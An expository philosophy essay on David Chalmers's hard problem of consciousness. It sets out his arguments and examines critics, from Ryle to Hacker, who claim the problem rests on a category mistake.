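# Chalmers's Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Claim That It Rests on a Category Mistake

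## The hard problem as Chalmers stated it in 1995

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with experience. When someone has a toothache, nerves fire, signals travel, and the person winces and calls a dentist. A scientist could in principle describe all of this, but it is not obvious how the description would explain why the tooth hurts. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers named the problem in a 1994 talk in Tucson, Arizona. He published the argument in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), claiming that a complete account of what the brain does would leave open why any of it feels like something.

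In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 62.4% took the hard problem to be genuine and 29.7% said that there is no such problem. Some of those who reject it think the question rests on a category mistake, meaning that it treats something as belonging to a kind to which it does not belong, and so makes no proper sense. Judging that charge requires knowing Chalmers's argument in some detail, partly because the argument includes a test for telling a real question from a confused one.

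### Experience, function and the explanatory gap

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is the felt side of a mental state, such as the hurting in a toothache. The usual way of identifying it comes from *What is it like to be a bat?*, in which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) proposed that a creature has conscious mental states exactly when there is "something it is like", from its own point of view, to be that creature. Nagel chose bats because they find their way by sonar, a sense that people lack. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth learns at most what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Detailed knowledge of bat neurophysiology does not seem to supply that either.

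Nagel also made two points that Chalmers would take further. The first was that any account of the mind in terms of functional states or causal roles is logically compatible with the absence of experience, since one could ascribe the same states to robots that behaved like people but felt nothing. The second was that the relation of mind to brain is therefore unlike textbook cases of scientific reduction, such as water to H2O or the gene to DNA. Nagel thought it a mistake to infer that the mind is not physical, and said only that nobody yet has a conception of how it could be physical.

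Chalmers uses "function" for any causal role that a state or process plays in producing behaviour. This is broader than the ordinary sense of what a thing is for, as pumping blood is the function of the heart. A toothache, for example, makes people wince, draws their attention to the tooth, gets them to chew on the other side and leads them to say that it hurts. These are all functions in Chalmers's sense, whether or not evolution selected for them or anyone intended them.

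Physicalism, which Chalmers calls "materialism", is the view that everything is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. According to Daniel Stoljar's *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, physicalism is true of a possible world if every property that anything has in that world is necessitated by some physical property or complex of physical properties. To necessitate something is to make its absence impossible. Physicalism can therefore be true even if physics never mentions toothaches, as long as a toothache could not have been absent given all the physical facts.

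The "explanatory gap" is the lack of a link between an account of physical processes and an account of experience. Joseph Levine coined the phrase in his 1983 article *Materialism and Qualia*. Saul Kripke had argued that pain cannot be the same thing as any given brain process, because one can conceive of the pain without the process. Levine wanted to turn this argument about what exists into one about what we can know and explain. A gap in explanation does not by itself refute physicalism, and much of the later debate is about whether Levine's weaker conclusion can be used to establish Kripke's stronger one.

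### What makes the easy problems easy

Chalmers begins by separating the different things that people call "consciousness". Most of them, he thinks, raise no deep puzzle. They include

- discriminating and categorising stimuli, and reacting to them;
- integrating information;
- reporting one's mental states;
- having access to one's own internal states;
- focusing attention;
- controlling behaviour deliberately;
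- being awake as opposed to asleep.

Chalmers called the problems of explaining these abilities the "easy problems" because researchers already know what a solution would look like. "Easy" is a relative term, and he expected the details to take a century or two of difficult research.

They know this because each of the abilities is defined by its function. Reportability, for example, is just the ability of a system to produce verbal reports of information about its internal states. If neuroscientists find the mechanism that retrieves this information and passes it on to speech, and show how it works, they have explained reportability. The other abilities on the list can be explained in the same way, and once a mechanism has been shown to perform the function, no question remains. The mechanism can be described in terms of neurons or, more abstractly, computations, and either explanation is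 satisfactory.

The hard problem does not fit this pattern. Chalmers says that even after we explain all the functions associated with experience, we can still ask why experience accompanies their performance. He complains that writers on the subject often lose sight of this difference. They begin with the mystery of subjective feeling, then present a theory of reportability or introspective access, and conclude that consciousness is tractable after all. He says this makes the reader feel like the victim of a "bait-and-switch".

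The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the article and then 26 commentaries on it, some of which objected to how it separated the easy problems from the hard one. Chalmers replied in 1997 in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. The philosopher E. J. Lowe had argued that a real report requires thought and that thought requires consciousness, so explaining functions alone cannot explain reports. Chalmers considered this a dispute about the word "report". If the noises an unconscious system makes don't count as reports, we can call them pseudo-reports, and the easy problem is then to explain those. He added that if he were writing the article again, he would reword its list of easy problems to make clear that only the functioning counts. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, had pointed out that attention, supposedly an easy topic, also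 has a felt side. Chalmers agreed. Attention, memory and vision each raise an easy question about how the brain does something and a hard question about why doing it feels like anything.

This is a sensible clarification, but it changes how one should read the list. The distinction is now between two questions about the same ability, and it holds only if the questions really are different.

### The comparison with genes

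Chalmers compares experience with the gene to argue that explaining the mind's functions and explaining experience are two separate problems. To explain the gene, biologists had to find the mechanism that stores and transmits hereditary information, which turned out to be DNA. Someone who understood this account but objected that it had not explained how DNA is a gene would be making a conceptual mistake. Being a gene just means storing and transmitting that information, so there is no further fact about being a gene to explain.

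Someone who has followed a complete account of the brain could still object that it explains how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but not how anyone experiences it. According to Chalmers, this person is not making a conceptual mistake. The objection raises "a nontrivial further question", namely why all the processing does not go on "in the dark", without any inner feel. He thinks explaining the relevant functions is enough for genes, learning, life and the other things that the higher-level sciences explain, and that experience is almost unique in requiring more.

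In 1997 Chalmers expanded on the difference between genes and experience. The facts about genes follow a priori from the facts about DNA. Anyone who had the relevant concepts and knew DNA's structure and its role in reproducing organisms could work out the facts about genes without further experiment. Geneticists don't have to posit a special law that a gene is present wherever some unit encodes and transmits hereditary characteristics. He holds that no such inference is available for experience. On his view, someone who had the concept of pain and knew everything about the processing in a brain still couldn't conclude from this that the brain's owner was in pain.

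In his *Scientific American* article *The Puzzle of Conscious Experience* (1995), Chalmers illustrated the difference between the easy problems and the hard problem with a thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. She knows the answers to the easy problems, such as how the brain sorts wavelengths and how people come to apply colour words to them, but she does not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers contrasted this with genetics, where Mary could work out the facts about genes from the facts about DNA without leaving her room.

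Chalmers allows that experience may play an important role in thinking, and even that research into some function might one day lead to the insight that explains experience. That would be a bonus, though, because we know in advance only for the easy problems that explaining the function will be enough.

The comparison with genes supplies a criterion for telling a confused demand for explanation from a proper one, and the criterion seems right for genes. It is harder to apply to experience, because the result depends on whether the concept of experience is implicitly a concept of some function. If it were, asking how anyone experiences the information would be as confused as asking how DNA is a gene. A critic who holds this view can accept the point about genes and still reject the hard problem. Chalmers admits that he has no independent argument on this point. He wrote in 1997 that his arguments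 take for granted that there is consciousness in a sense distinct from discrimination, report and other functions, and he saw "some justice" in the complaint that an opponent need not grant this. But he thought it so plainly the natural starting point that the burden of proof falls on whoever denies it.

### The argument from structure and dynamics

So far the argument has been about functions. Chalmers also has a more general argument against the hope that another part of science, such as quantum mechanics or a physics nobody has thought of yet, could do better. It takes up only a few sentences of the 1995 article, but Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, laid it out in three steps. With the conclusion added, it runs roughly as follows.

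1. A physical account of the world describes structure and dynamics and nothing else.
2. Whatever follows a priori from truths about structure and dynamics is a further truth about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths of this kind.
4. So truths about experience do not follow a priori from any physical account of the world.

"Structure" here means how things are related in space, time and the more abstract spaces of mathematical physics, and "dynamics" means how those relations change. Chalmers supports premise 1 by pointing out that physics places particles, fields and waves in space and time and gives them properties such as mass and charge. Physicists characterise these properties by the range of values they can take and by the effects that one state has on another. To have mass, for instance, is to resist acceleration in a certain way. Relativity and quantum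 mechanics introduced new structures and new rules for how they change. Chalmers expects later theories to do the same, because physicists introduce new properties to explain phenomena they have already described in terms of structure and behaviour.

Premise 2 allows for surprising results. Chemistry emerges from physics and biology from chemistry, and someone who looked only at the equations might never have guessed it. But what emerges is still a more complicated arrangement with more complicated behaviour. This is also why reductive explanation, which explains a high-level phenomenon wholly in terms of simpler physical processes, has done so well elsewhere. People wanted to know how living things grow, metabolise and reproduce, and these are questions about structure and dynamics.

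The argument depends most on premise 3. Chalmers says that for any description of structure and dynamics, one can conceive of something that fits it but has no experience (philosophers call a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience a zombie). An obvious objection is that experience has a structure of its own. The visual field has a geometry. Colours vary in hue, saturation and intensity, which form a three-dimensional space, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Chalmers accepts this, and he thinks neuroscience can help explain the structure of experience if one assumes that experience exists. He replies that there is more to experience than its structure. It seems intelligible that two people could have their red and green experiences swapped, with all the similarities and differences between their colours unchanged.

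This argument explains why Chalmers was unimpressed by proposals to add a special ingredient to brain science. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that mathematical insight depends on processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, that would help explain how mathematicians reach their results, but not why a non-algorithmic process should feel like anything. Chaos theory has the same problem, since "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics". Chalmers attributed the popularity of quantum mechanics in such proposals to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery": consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so perhaps the two mysteries have one source.

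Line 4 is a conclusion about explanation, and it is compatible with physicalism as Stoljar defines it. Concluding that experience is not physical requires the further premise that what cannot be explained physically is not itself physical. Chalmers states this premise separately. Levine, who accepts the explanatory gap, does not take this step. The premise is a substantial claim about the world, and the gene comparison does not support it.

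Later critics have mostly challenged the word "structure". Stoljar considers the simplest reading, on which a structural truth is a truth about a relation, and finds that all three premises fail. There is no reason to think that physics can describe only relations. We can deduce the shape of a region from the relations between the points in it, and a shape is not a relation. And some truths about experience are relational, such as the truth that one pain is more intense than another. The philosopher Torin Alter has suggested that such truths are not *solely* about relations, because they are also about pain. Stoljar answers that the same is true of physics, since the truth that the Earth is heavier than the moon is about the physical world as well as a relation. He also rejects more refined definitions, including one by Derk Pereboom that many defenders of the argument have adopted.

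In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, Luke Roelofs addresses a problem that two of Chalmers's own views create for his structure-and-dynamics argument. Chalmers came to count truths about space and time as structural, and to define spatial and temporal terms by their role in causing spatial and temporal experiences. Together, these views make some structural truths partly about experience, so the argument's premise about structure and consciousness is trivially false. Roelofs thinks a small, well-motivated change to the premise avoids the problem.

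These are real problems for anyone who wants the argument in a finished form, but they help an ordinary physicalist less than one might expect. Stoljar wants to keep open the possibility that an ideal future physics will account for experience by describing properties we don't yet know about. He does not claim that present-day physics can do so. Someone who suspects that the hard problem rests on a confusion will have little interest in the limits of physics and will instead attack the third premise, that truths about experience are of a different kind from truths about structure and dynamics. That premise restates the gene comparison in more general terms.

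### Two theories of the time

Chalmers tested his diagnosis on two theories that were prominent in the early 1990s. One was Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 proposal that the basis of consciousness lies in certain oscillations in the cerebral cortex, at 35 to 75 hertz. They proposed this because the oscillations seemed to accompany awareness in both vision and smell, and because they suggested how the brain might achieve binding. The brain processes an object's colour and shape along separate pathways and has to bring the results together. Crick and Koch hypothesised that the groups of neurons representing the colour and the shape fire in synchrony, with the same frequency and phase, and so mark the two pieces of information as belonging to one object. They thought that the oscillations might also pass the combined information to working memory.

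If all of this is correct, the theory explains how the brain binds information and perhaps how it stores that information for later use. It connects the oscillations with experience only through these two functions, and it does not explain why the functions should come with experience. Chalmers adds that the brain may well bind information of which we are never conscious, but his main point does not depend on that. If we knew why binding gave rise to experience, the oscillations would fill in the neural detail, but we do not know this, and the oscillations do not explain it.

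Crick and Koch had not claimed otherwise. Chalmers quotes a 1992 interview in which Koch proposed to "forget about the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings", which might have no scientific solution, and to study visual awareness instead. In their commentary on his article, they suggested approaching the hard problem through meaning. Chalmers was doubtful. Neurobiology may explain "meaning" if the word stands for correlations between brain states and the environment, together with their effects on later processing, but one can still ask why we consciously experience the meaning. If the word stands for something richer that already involves experience, a functional explanation becomes much less likely.

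The other theory came from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* he described the mind as a large collection of specialised, nonconscious processors that communicate through a global workspace. A processor shares information by sending it to the workspace, which works like a blackboard that all the others can read. The contents of consciousness are whatever is on the blackboard at the time. Chalmers thought this promising as a theory of awareness, his term for the functional counterpart of experience, which is the availability of information for report and for the control of behaviour. A defender of the theory can say that we experience the information in the workspace because it is globally accessible, but this doesn't explain why global accessibility should give rise to experience.

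According to Chalmers, Baars answered this in conversation by suggesting that one might treat the connection as a brute fact, adding that psychologists are used to brute facts. Chalmers did not object, but he pointed out that a theory of consciousness would then contain at least one basic principle beyond its account of processing, which is very nearly Chalmers's own position.

Both cases fit the diagnosis, as expected, because if no functional theory can explain experience, any particular one will fail to explain it, whatever its details. The cases also show that some of the research had modest aims. Chalmers did not object to scientists who set experience aside, looked for the brain processes that accompany it, or tried to explain its structure. He criticized only those who denied that there was anything more to explain, and those who described some processing and then introduced experience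 without explaining how it arose.

### Naturalistic dualism

Chalmers calls it premature to conclude that experience lies beyond science, or at least beyond human intelligence, as the philosopher Colin McGinn had argued. Physicists have met phenomena before that they could not explain in terms of anything simpler. In the nineteenth century they tried and failed to explain electromagnetism by the kinds of mechanical processes they already understood. James Clerk Maxwell and others then took electromagnetic charge and forces as new fundamental components of the theory. Physicists take charge as basic and find the laws that connect it with everything else.

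Chalmers proposes treating experience as a basic feature of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. Further laws, which he calls psychophysical, would link physical processes to the experiences they give rise to. These laws would add to the laws of physics without changing them, since physics appears to form a closed system in which every physical event has a physical cause. The view is a form of dualism because it posits properties beyond those of physics. He calls it naturalistic dualism because it has no place for souls or miracles, and because the world, as he pictures it, still reduces to a few basic entities obeying simple laws.

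He sketched what some of the laws might look like. The principle of structural coherence ties the structure of experience to the structure of awareness, so the three dimensions of colour experience, for example, have a counterpart in awareness. The principle of organizational invariance holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. He argues for this second principle by reducing its denial to absurdity. He imagines a brain and a silicon system that share their organisation exactly, though one experiences red where the other experiences blue. If the brain's neurons are replaced by chips a few at a time, two systems somewhere along the series must differ in experience even though they differ in less than a tenth of their parts. The silicon version of the differing part could then be built into the system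 that still has the neural version, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change the subject's experience from red to blue and back again. But the organisation would stay the same, so the subject could not notice the change, however closely he or she attended to the colour. Chalmers finds this too implausible to believe.

The result is consistent with the claim that one can conceive of the same functions without experience, because Chalmers takes the principle to be a law of nature, and what a law of nature rules out may still be conceivable. The result also shows how closely he thinks experience follows function in the actual world. He described his third and most basic principle, that information has a physical and a phenomenal aspect, as more of an idea than a theory.

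One commentator, Eugene Mills, thought that none of this solves the hard problem. In his view, laws that link brain states to experiences are just a sophisticated list of correlations, and finding correlations was always an easy problem. Chalmers replied with the case of Newton, whose critics objected that he had not explained why there should be a gravitational force. He had not, but we still accept gravity as the explanation of why apples fall, because one simple law covers an enormous range of cases. If "solving the hard problem" means deriving experience from physics, Chalmers agrees that nobody can solve it, and he suggests calling that the impossible problem.

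The appeal to Maxwell and Newton is more persuasive about the form such a theory could take than about the evidence for it. Physicists accepted charge because it accounted for the measurable behaviour of bodies, and anyone could check the measurements. A psychophysical law would explain no behaviour that physics had left unexplained, and Chalmers concedes that it could not be tested conclusively in a way open to all observers. Researchers would have to rely on their own experience, the reports of others and the simplicity of the theory. A related problem is that if the physical world is closed and experience is an addition to it, experience seems to have no effect on what people do, including what they say about their experiences. In 1997 Chalmers called this last consequence "at least very odd". He found no fatal flaw in it, but he preferred to look for a view that avoids it.

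### An old difficulty and the replies to it

The success of the phrase "hard problem" surprised Chalmers. In 1997 he wrote that he had received more credit than he deserved, and that everyone had known what the hard problem was all along. The article had contributed "a catchy name, a minor reformulation of philosophically familiar points", and one particular approach to them. This description is modest but accurate. Besides Nagel and Levine, Chalmers cites the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who argued in 1925 that even a "mathematical archangel" with complete knowledge of the atoms in ammonia could not deduce what ammonia smells like. The 1995 article made the difficulty harder to avoid by sorting the questions about consciousness, so that anyone with a theory could expect to be told which of them it answered.

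Chalmers's formulation also made the possible replies easier to tell apart. He divides physicalists into two types. Type-A physicalists deny that anything remains to be explained once the functions are explained, either because experience does not exist or because the word "experience", properly understood, stands for some function. Type-B physicalists grant that the concept of experience differs from any concept of a function, but hold that experience is a physical process all the same, as water is H2O. Illusionists side with type A and try to explain why experience, as philosophers describe it, seems to exist. Panpsychists agree with Chalmers that structure and dynamics are not enough, and hold that the matter whose structure physics describes has experience in some simple form. Those who speak of a category mistake object to the question itself. They think that asking why experience accompanies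 the functions is much the same mistake as asking how DNA is a gene.

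## Category mistakes, from Ryle to Hacker

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and made it famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), almost fifty years before Chalmers's article. In the opening chapter, *Descartes' Myth*, he explained it mainly by example. A foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. Someone has to explain to him that the University is the way these institutions are organised, not another institution beside them. Once he has seen them and understood how they work together, he has seen the University. His mistake was to put the University in the same category as the Bodleian Library.

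Another foreigner, watching his first game of cricket, learns what the bowlers, batsmen, fielders and umpires do, then complains that he cannot see whose job it is to supply the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they already have, so a bowler who bowls keenly is not performing a second task in addition to bowling.

These visitors did not know how to use the words "university" and "team spirit". Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept correctly in daily life but misplace it when they think abstractly. A student of politics may know how the Home Office is related to the Church of England but be unable to say how either is related to the British Constitution. The Constitution is not an institution in the same sense, so a student who thinks of it as one will find it strangely hidden. Similarly, a man who thinks of the Average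 Taxpayer as a fellow citizen will wonder why he never meets him in the street, and will come to think of him as a sort of ghost. Critics of the hard problem have found this part of Ryle especially useful because it explains how a sense of mystery could come from misclassifying something ordinary.

### What Ryle accused Descartes of

Ryle attacked what he called the official doctrine, which he traced chiefly to Descartes. According to this doctrine, every person has a body, which occupies space, obeys mechanical laws and is open to public view, and a mind, which is not in space and which only its owner can observe. Ryle named this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

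Ryle charged Descartes with representing the facts of mental life as belonging to one logical type when they belong to another. He did not object to Descartes's belief in mental life, or accuse him of getting the composition of the mind wrong. According to Ryle, Descartes correctly saw that we cannot describe thinking, feeling and acting on purpose solely in the terms of physics, chemistry and physiology, but wrongly concluded that we must describe them in a parallel set of terms. Descartes reasoned that because the body is a complex organised unit, the mind must be another such unit, made of different stuff, and that because bodily movements have mechanical causes, intelligent behaviour must have non-mechanical ones. Ryle called the result a "para-mechanical hypothesis". He took the old difficulty about how the mind moves the body as evidence of this thinking, since only someone who already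 pictured the mind as a second machine would look for the connecting parts.

Ryle also offered a test for category mistakes, which is whether joining two terms with "and" produces an absurdity. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Saying that someone came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair is absurd in a similar way. Ryle held that "there are physical processes and mental processes" is a conjunction of this sort. Each half is acceptable by itself, since long division and making a joke are mental processes, but adding them to the physical processes as further items on one list is absurd.

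### What the charge needs in order to reach Chalmers

Chalmers does not posit a second substance, and he agrees with Ryle about much else. In Chalmers's own example, someone who still asks how DNA is a gene is making the same mistake as Ryle's foreigner makes about the University. *Hacker's Skepticism*, an online summary of Peter Hacker's views by the television series Closer to Truth, describes the category mistake as imagining that consciousness is an object or entity in the brain. Chalmers can accept that this would be a mistake, because he is asking about a property of mental states.

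Giving up mental substance, however, is not quite enough to escape Ryle's objection. Ryle said Descartes had wrongly applied the same framework to both mind and body, and that framework included attributes, states and processes as well as things. A follower of Ryle will therefore see the same mistake in Chalmers's proposal to list experience alongside mass and charge.

But Chalmers's resemblance to Descartes does not show that he makes a category mistake. The visitor to Oxford can be corrected because anyone who has the concept of a university can see that the colleges, suitably organised, leave nothing out. To correct Chalmers in the same way, a critic has to add the premise that experience stands to the functions of the brain as the University stands to its colleges, or as team spirit stands to bowling and batting. Ryle's examples illustrate what it would mean for this premise to be true,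 but they give no reason to believe it. Later versions of the charge, including those of the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci and the physicist Carlo Rovelli, are partly attempts to supply one.

### What kind of defect is a category mistake?

Dissolving a problem by calling it a category mistake also requires knowing what is wrong with category mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor starts from examples such as "The number two is blue" and declines to define the term. A typical dictionary definition describes the error as giving something a quality that can only "properly" belong to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", then "Two is odd" counts as a category mistake, though it is just false. If it means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" counts as one. We could stipulate that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless,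 but that would take a side in the main dispute about them. Magidor therefore relies on our ability to recognise the peculiar oddness of clear cases, though this too depends on context. For example, "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to others.

Ryle believed that category mistakes are meaningless. He took the idea from Bertrand Russell, who had found a paradox about sets that are not members of themselves. Russell proposed that it is meaningless to say that a set is, or is not, a member of itself. If he was right, the paradox cannot be stated. Ryle hoped to dispose of many more philosophical puzzles in this way. His view became so widely accepted that Arthur Prior, who thought category mistakes were false, complained in 1954 that people like him had to count themselves "among the heretics". W. V. Quine, another dissenter,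 attributed this consensus to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

The view that category mistakes are meaningless is still popular, but Magidor sets out several difficulties for it. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is meaningful if the speaker is thinking about a pen, and it presumably keeps its meaning if the speaker is thinking about the number two. It can be true that Jane dreamt that her toothbrush was pregnant, which is hard to explain if the words after "that" mean nothing. And if a theory explains how "The desk is green" and "Two is prime" get their meanings from their parts, it will tend to assign a meaning to "Two is green" as well.

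Other philosophers hold that category mistakes have a meaning but are neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson argues against any such gap. If it is not true that two is green, then two is not green. If it is not false either, then it is not the case that two is not green. These conclusions contradict each other, so a defender of the gap has to give up a very natural principle about truth. A simpler suggestion is that category mistakes are false, and sound odd because nobody could have a reason to assert them. But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and does not sound odd in the same way, while "The number two isn't green" does sound odd even though it is true on this view.

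Another account explains category mistakes as failed presuppositions. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, and "The number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour. This would explain why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds so much better than its second half alone. But the account does not easily distinguish category mistakes from sentences like "The king of France is bald", which also have a failed presupposition but are not category mistakes.

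How much a critic gains from calling the hard problem a category mistake depends on which of these accounts is right. If category mistakes are meaningless, and asking why experience accompanies the brain's functions is one, then a person who asks this has not asked anything, and no answer is needed. If they are false, the critic must show that experience is not something further, which is what the two sides already disagree about. If they are failures of presupposition, the critic is in much the same position, because the other side can defend what it presupposes. Magidor imagines a philosopher who announces that afterimages have colours, as concrete objects do, and adds that this afterimage is green. Listeners may disagree, but the remark does not strike them as a category mistake. Chalmers, too, openly defends the assumption behind his question. Even on Ryle's own view, the critic has to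 show that the question is like the clear cases of category mistakes, and Magidor remarks that the connection between Ryle's attack on dualism and sentences such as "Saturday is in bed" is not entirely clear.

Some later uses of the term are even further from these sentences. In *Philosophy Cannot Ground Science*, Villamor Iglesias (2023) draws on Ryle and the later Wittgenstein to criticise scientists who think the existence of consciousness is self-evident because, if it seems to you that you are conscious, then you are. He replies that they have brought a word from philosophy or everyday talk into science without meeting the scientific standard of evidence, and he calls this mixing of standards a category mistake. His complaint is about evidence, but a question can make sense before anyone has scientific evidence for the thing it concerns.

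### Hacker on knowing one's own mind

P. M. S. Hacker, an Oxford philosopher best known for his commentaries on Wittgenstein, wants to show that consciousness studies rests on confusion. Like Ryle, he thinks the remedy is to look at how we use words. *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness* (Hacker, 2012) begins with the history of the word. The ancient Greeks and Romans had no term for consciousness. Aristotle's followers thought of the mind as a set of powers, chiefly reason and the rational will, which we learn about by observing how people exercise them. The Latin *conscius* meant sharing knowledge with someone, and the English "conscious" began with a similar meaning in the early seventeenth century. It soon came to mean being aware of something, such as the late hour or a neighbour's faults. People did not use "consciousness" for being awake until the mid-nineteenth century.

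Descartes used the term only once in the *Meditations* of 1641, and explained it only after critics raised objections. He came to use it for a direct and infallible knowledge of what is passing in one's own mind. Nearly fifty years later, Locke compared it to an inner sense by which we perceive that we perceive. This produced a picture in which each of us knows our own mind better than the material world, and nobody else really knows our mind at all. Hacker thinks this picture has misled philosophers ever since.

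People managed to think about the mind without this concept, but that doesn't make the concept faulty, since most scientific concepts were also developed late. Hacker's case against the concept depends on his argument about doubt and certainty.

Hacker agrees that a person in severe pain cannot doubt that he is in pain, but he rejects the inference most philosophers draw, that the person is certain of it. He argues that being certain means having excluded doubt. We can be certain when evidence rules out every real alternative, but in other cases doubt makes no sense. If a man walking through a wood touched each great oak and said he doubted whether it was a tree, we would think him deranged. Where there is no possible doubt to exclude, Hacker concludes, there is no certainty either. He thinks knowledge likewise requires a possible mistake to exclude, so a person in pain neither knows that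 he is in pain nor is ignorant of it. The person has the pain and can say so. "I know I am in pain" means no more than "I really am in pain".

If there is no such knowledge, we don't need a special faculty to supply it. Philosophers thought there must be an inner sense because people can say what they feel without consulting evidence, just as they can say what they see. But this sense would have no organ, would work equally well in all conditions and would never fail. Hacker replies that perceiving is a kind of success, and that nobody can succeed where failure is logically impossible. To feel a pain in one's foot is to have it, and saying "My foot hurts" no more reports a discovery than a groan does. People do introspect, and Proust was good at it, but they do it by reflecting on their character and motives, and they often deceive themselves.

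Oddly, this means that a dentist can know that a patient is in pain but the patient cannot. Hacker accepts this, though one might prefer to say that the patient has the highest degree of certainty rather than none. If he is right, Chalmers can no longer say that we know experience better than anything else, and he has less reason to place the burden of proof on those who doubt that experience is distinct from function. But a patient who does not "know" about a toothache in Hacker's sense still has one, and we can still ask why it hurts.

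### The case against "what it is like"

Later in his paper, Hacker argues that "there is something it is like", the phrase that Nagel made standard, is nonsense. His argument is as follows, with its application to the hard problem spelled out.

1. Someone who asks "What was it like for you to do that?" wants to know how you found it, and is not asking for a comparison.
2. The answer is "It was wonderful" or "It was boring", never "It was like wonderful".
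3. If we generalise from such an answer, we get "There is something that it was for you to do that, namely wonderful". The word "like" drops out.
4. So "there is something it is like to have this experience" is malformed. It crosses the grammar of a comparison with the grammar of a report on how someone found something.
5. The hard problem is the problem of explaining why there is something it is like to have an experience.
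6. So the hard problem, stated in this way, makes no sense.

Hacker has further objections that would apply even if the grammar were repaired. He argues that most experiences have no felt character. If you ask people what it was like to see a lamp post or the buttons on a shirt, they will be puzzled, or say that it was like nothing in particular. Nor do we tell experiences apart by how they feel, and redness is a property of the rose, not of seeing it. Smelling lilac may be exactly as delightful as smelling roses, and the difference lies in what one smells.

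He also rejects Nagel's question about the bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, because men can be soldiers too and she might have done something else. Only a bat can be a bat, and a bat cannot be anything else, so "What is it like for a bat to be a bat?" involves neither contrast. At most it means "What is a bat's life like?", which a zoologist can answer.

Hacker (2002), in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, applies the same treatment to Chalmers's question of why seeing red is "like this, rather than like that". Hacker answers that "this" must refer to something. If you point to a red sample, the question becomes why seeing red is seeing this colour, and the answer is that this is the colour we call red. If you try to point inwardly at the experience, you have said nothing, even to yourself. Hacker compares this attempt to Wittgenstein's example of a passenger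 in a hurry who pushes against the inside of a car.

Greg Janzen replied to Hacker in 2011 that philosophers use the phrase as a technical term, so its ordinary grammar doesn't matter. Farrell (2016), in *'What it is Like' Talk is not Technical Talk*, rejects this reply because he found people outside philosophy using such phrases about experience long before Nagel. A writer in 1891 mentioned someone not knowing what it is like to be scorched by lightning, and a 1938 newspaper described a blind man who regretted that he could not remember what it is like to see.

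Farrell's evidence defeats Janzen's defence, but it also creates a difficulty for Hacker. The blind man seems to have missed something about seeing itself, which is hard to fit with premise 1. He was surely not regretting that he could not remember whether seeing was pleasant or boring. The examples do less to support "there is something it is like", because most of them contain only the phrase "what it is like", and Hacker does not object to every use of that phrase.

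D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, address the longer phrase by starting with the verb "resembles". Alice can resemble a member of the basketball team even if there is no particular member she resembles, and even if the team no longer exists. She only needs properties typical of team members. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar suggest reading "like" in the same way, so that "there is something it is like to have a toothache" is true if having a toothache has some relevant property. On this reading the phrase keeps the word "like" without comparing the toothache to anything else, which is what premise 4 rules out.

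They then narrow the reading using Stoljar's (2016) proposal in *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness* that these sentences are about how an event affects someone. If Mary is anxious whenever Bill goes bungee jumping, we can ask what it is like for her when he jumps. The sentence has one place for the person who acts and another for the person affected. The same individual can presumably fill both, as when Bill's jump affects Bill. This also weakens the objection about the bat, since we can ask how being a bat affects the bat without comparing it to anyone else. The proposal creates a problem for Nagel's admirers, because we can also ask what it will be like for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union, and a country has no experiences. Still, it gives the phrase a legitimate meaning, which Hacker denied it had.

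### Is there still something to explain?

The best reply to Hacker is that, even if he is right about the grammar, facts about how we use a word may not settle whether there is something to explain. If someone found a flaw in the standard definition of "gene", biologists would still want to know why children resemble their parents. Hacker himself says that severe pain is awful and that only sentient creatures have experiences. So one can drop Nagel's phrase and still ask why damage to a tooth should result in anything awful.

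Hacker's footnotes strengthen this reply. He points out that the explanatory gap is much older than Levine. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as one walks into a mill, and finding only parts that push one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1866 T. H. Huxley compared the appearance of consciousness in irritated nerve tissue to that of the genie when Aladdin rubs his lamp. Both described the puzzle without the phrase that Hacker blames for the recent confusion. He can say that they had inherited the older confusions of Descartes and Locke, but then he has to show that the puzzle depends on those confusions, and his argument about "like" does not help with that.

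In the interview *Peter Hacker tells James Garvey that neuroscientists are talking nonsense*, Garvey objected by asking how setting aside "what it's like" could explain how consciousness arises from matter. Hacker told him to begin with elementary sentience. Hundreds of millions of years ago, there were creatures with light-sensitive cells that helped them avoid predators. Such cells evolved into eyes, which let creatures see and so become conscious of something moving in the undergrowth. Hacker said that consciousness cannot arise from mere matter, because it arises from the evolution of living organisms. He said we know broadly how this happened, and scientists can fill in the rest. In the 2012 paper, he lists some of their remaining questions, such as what sleep is for and how the brain keeps us awake.

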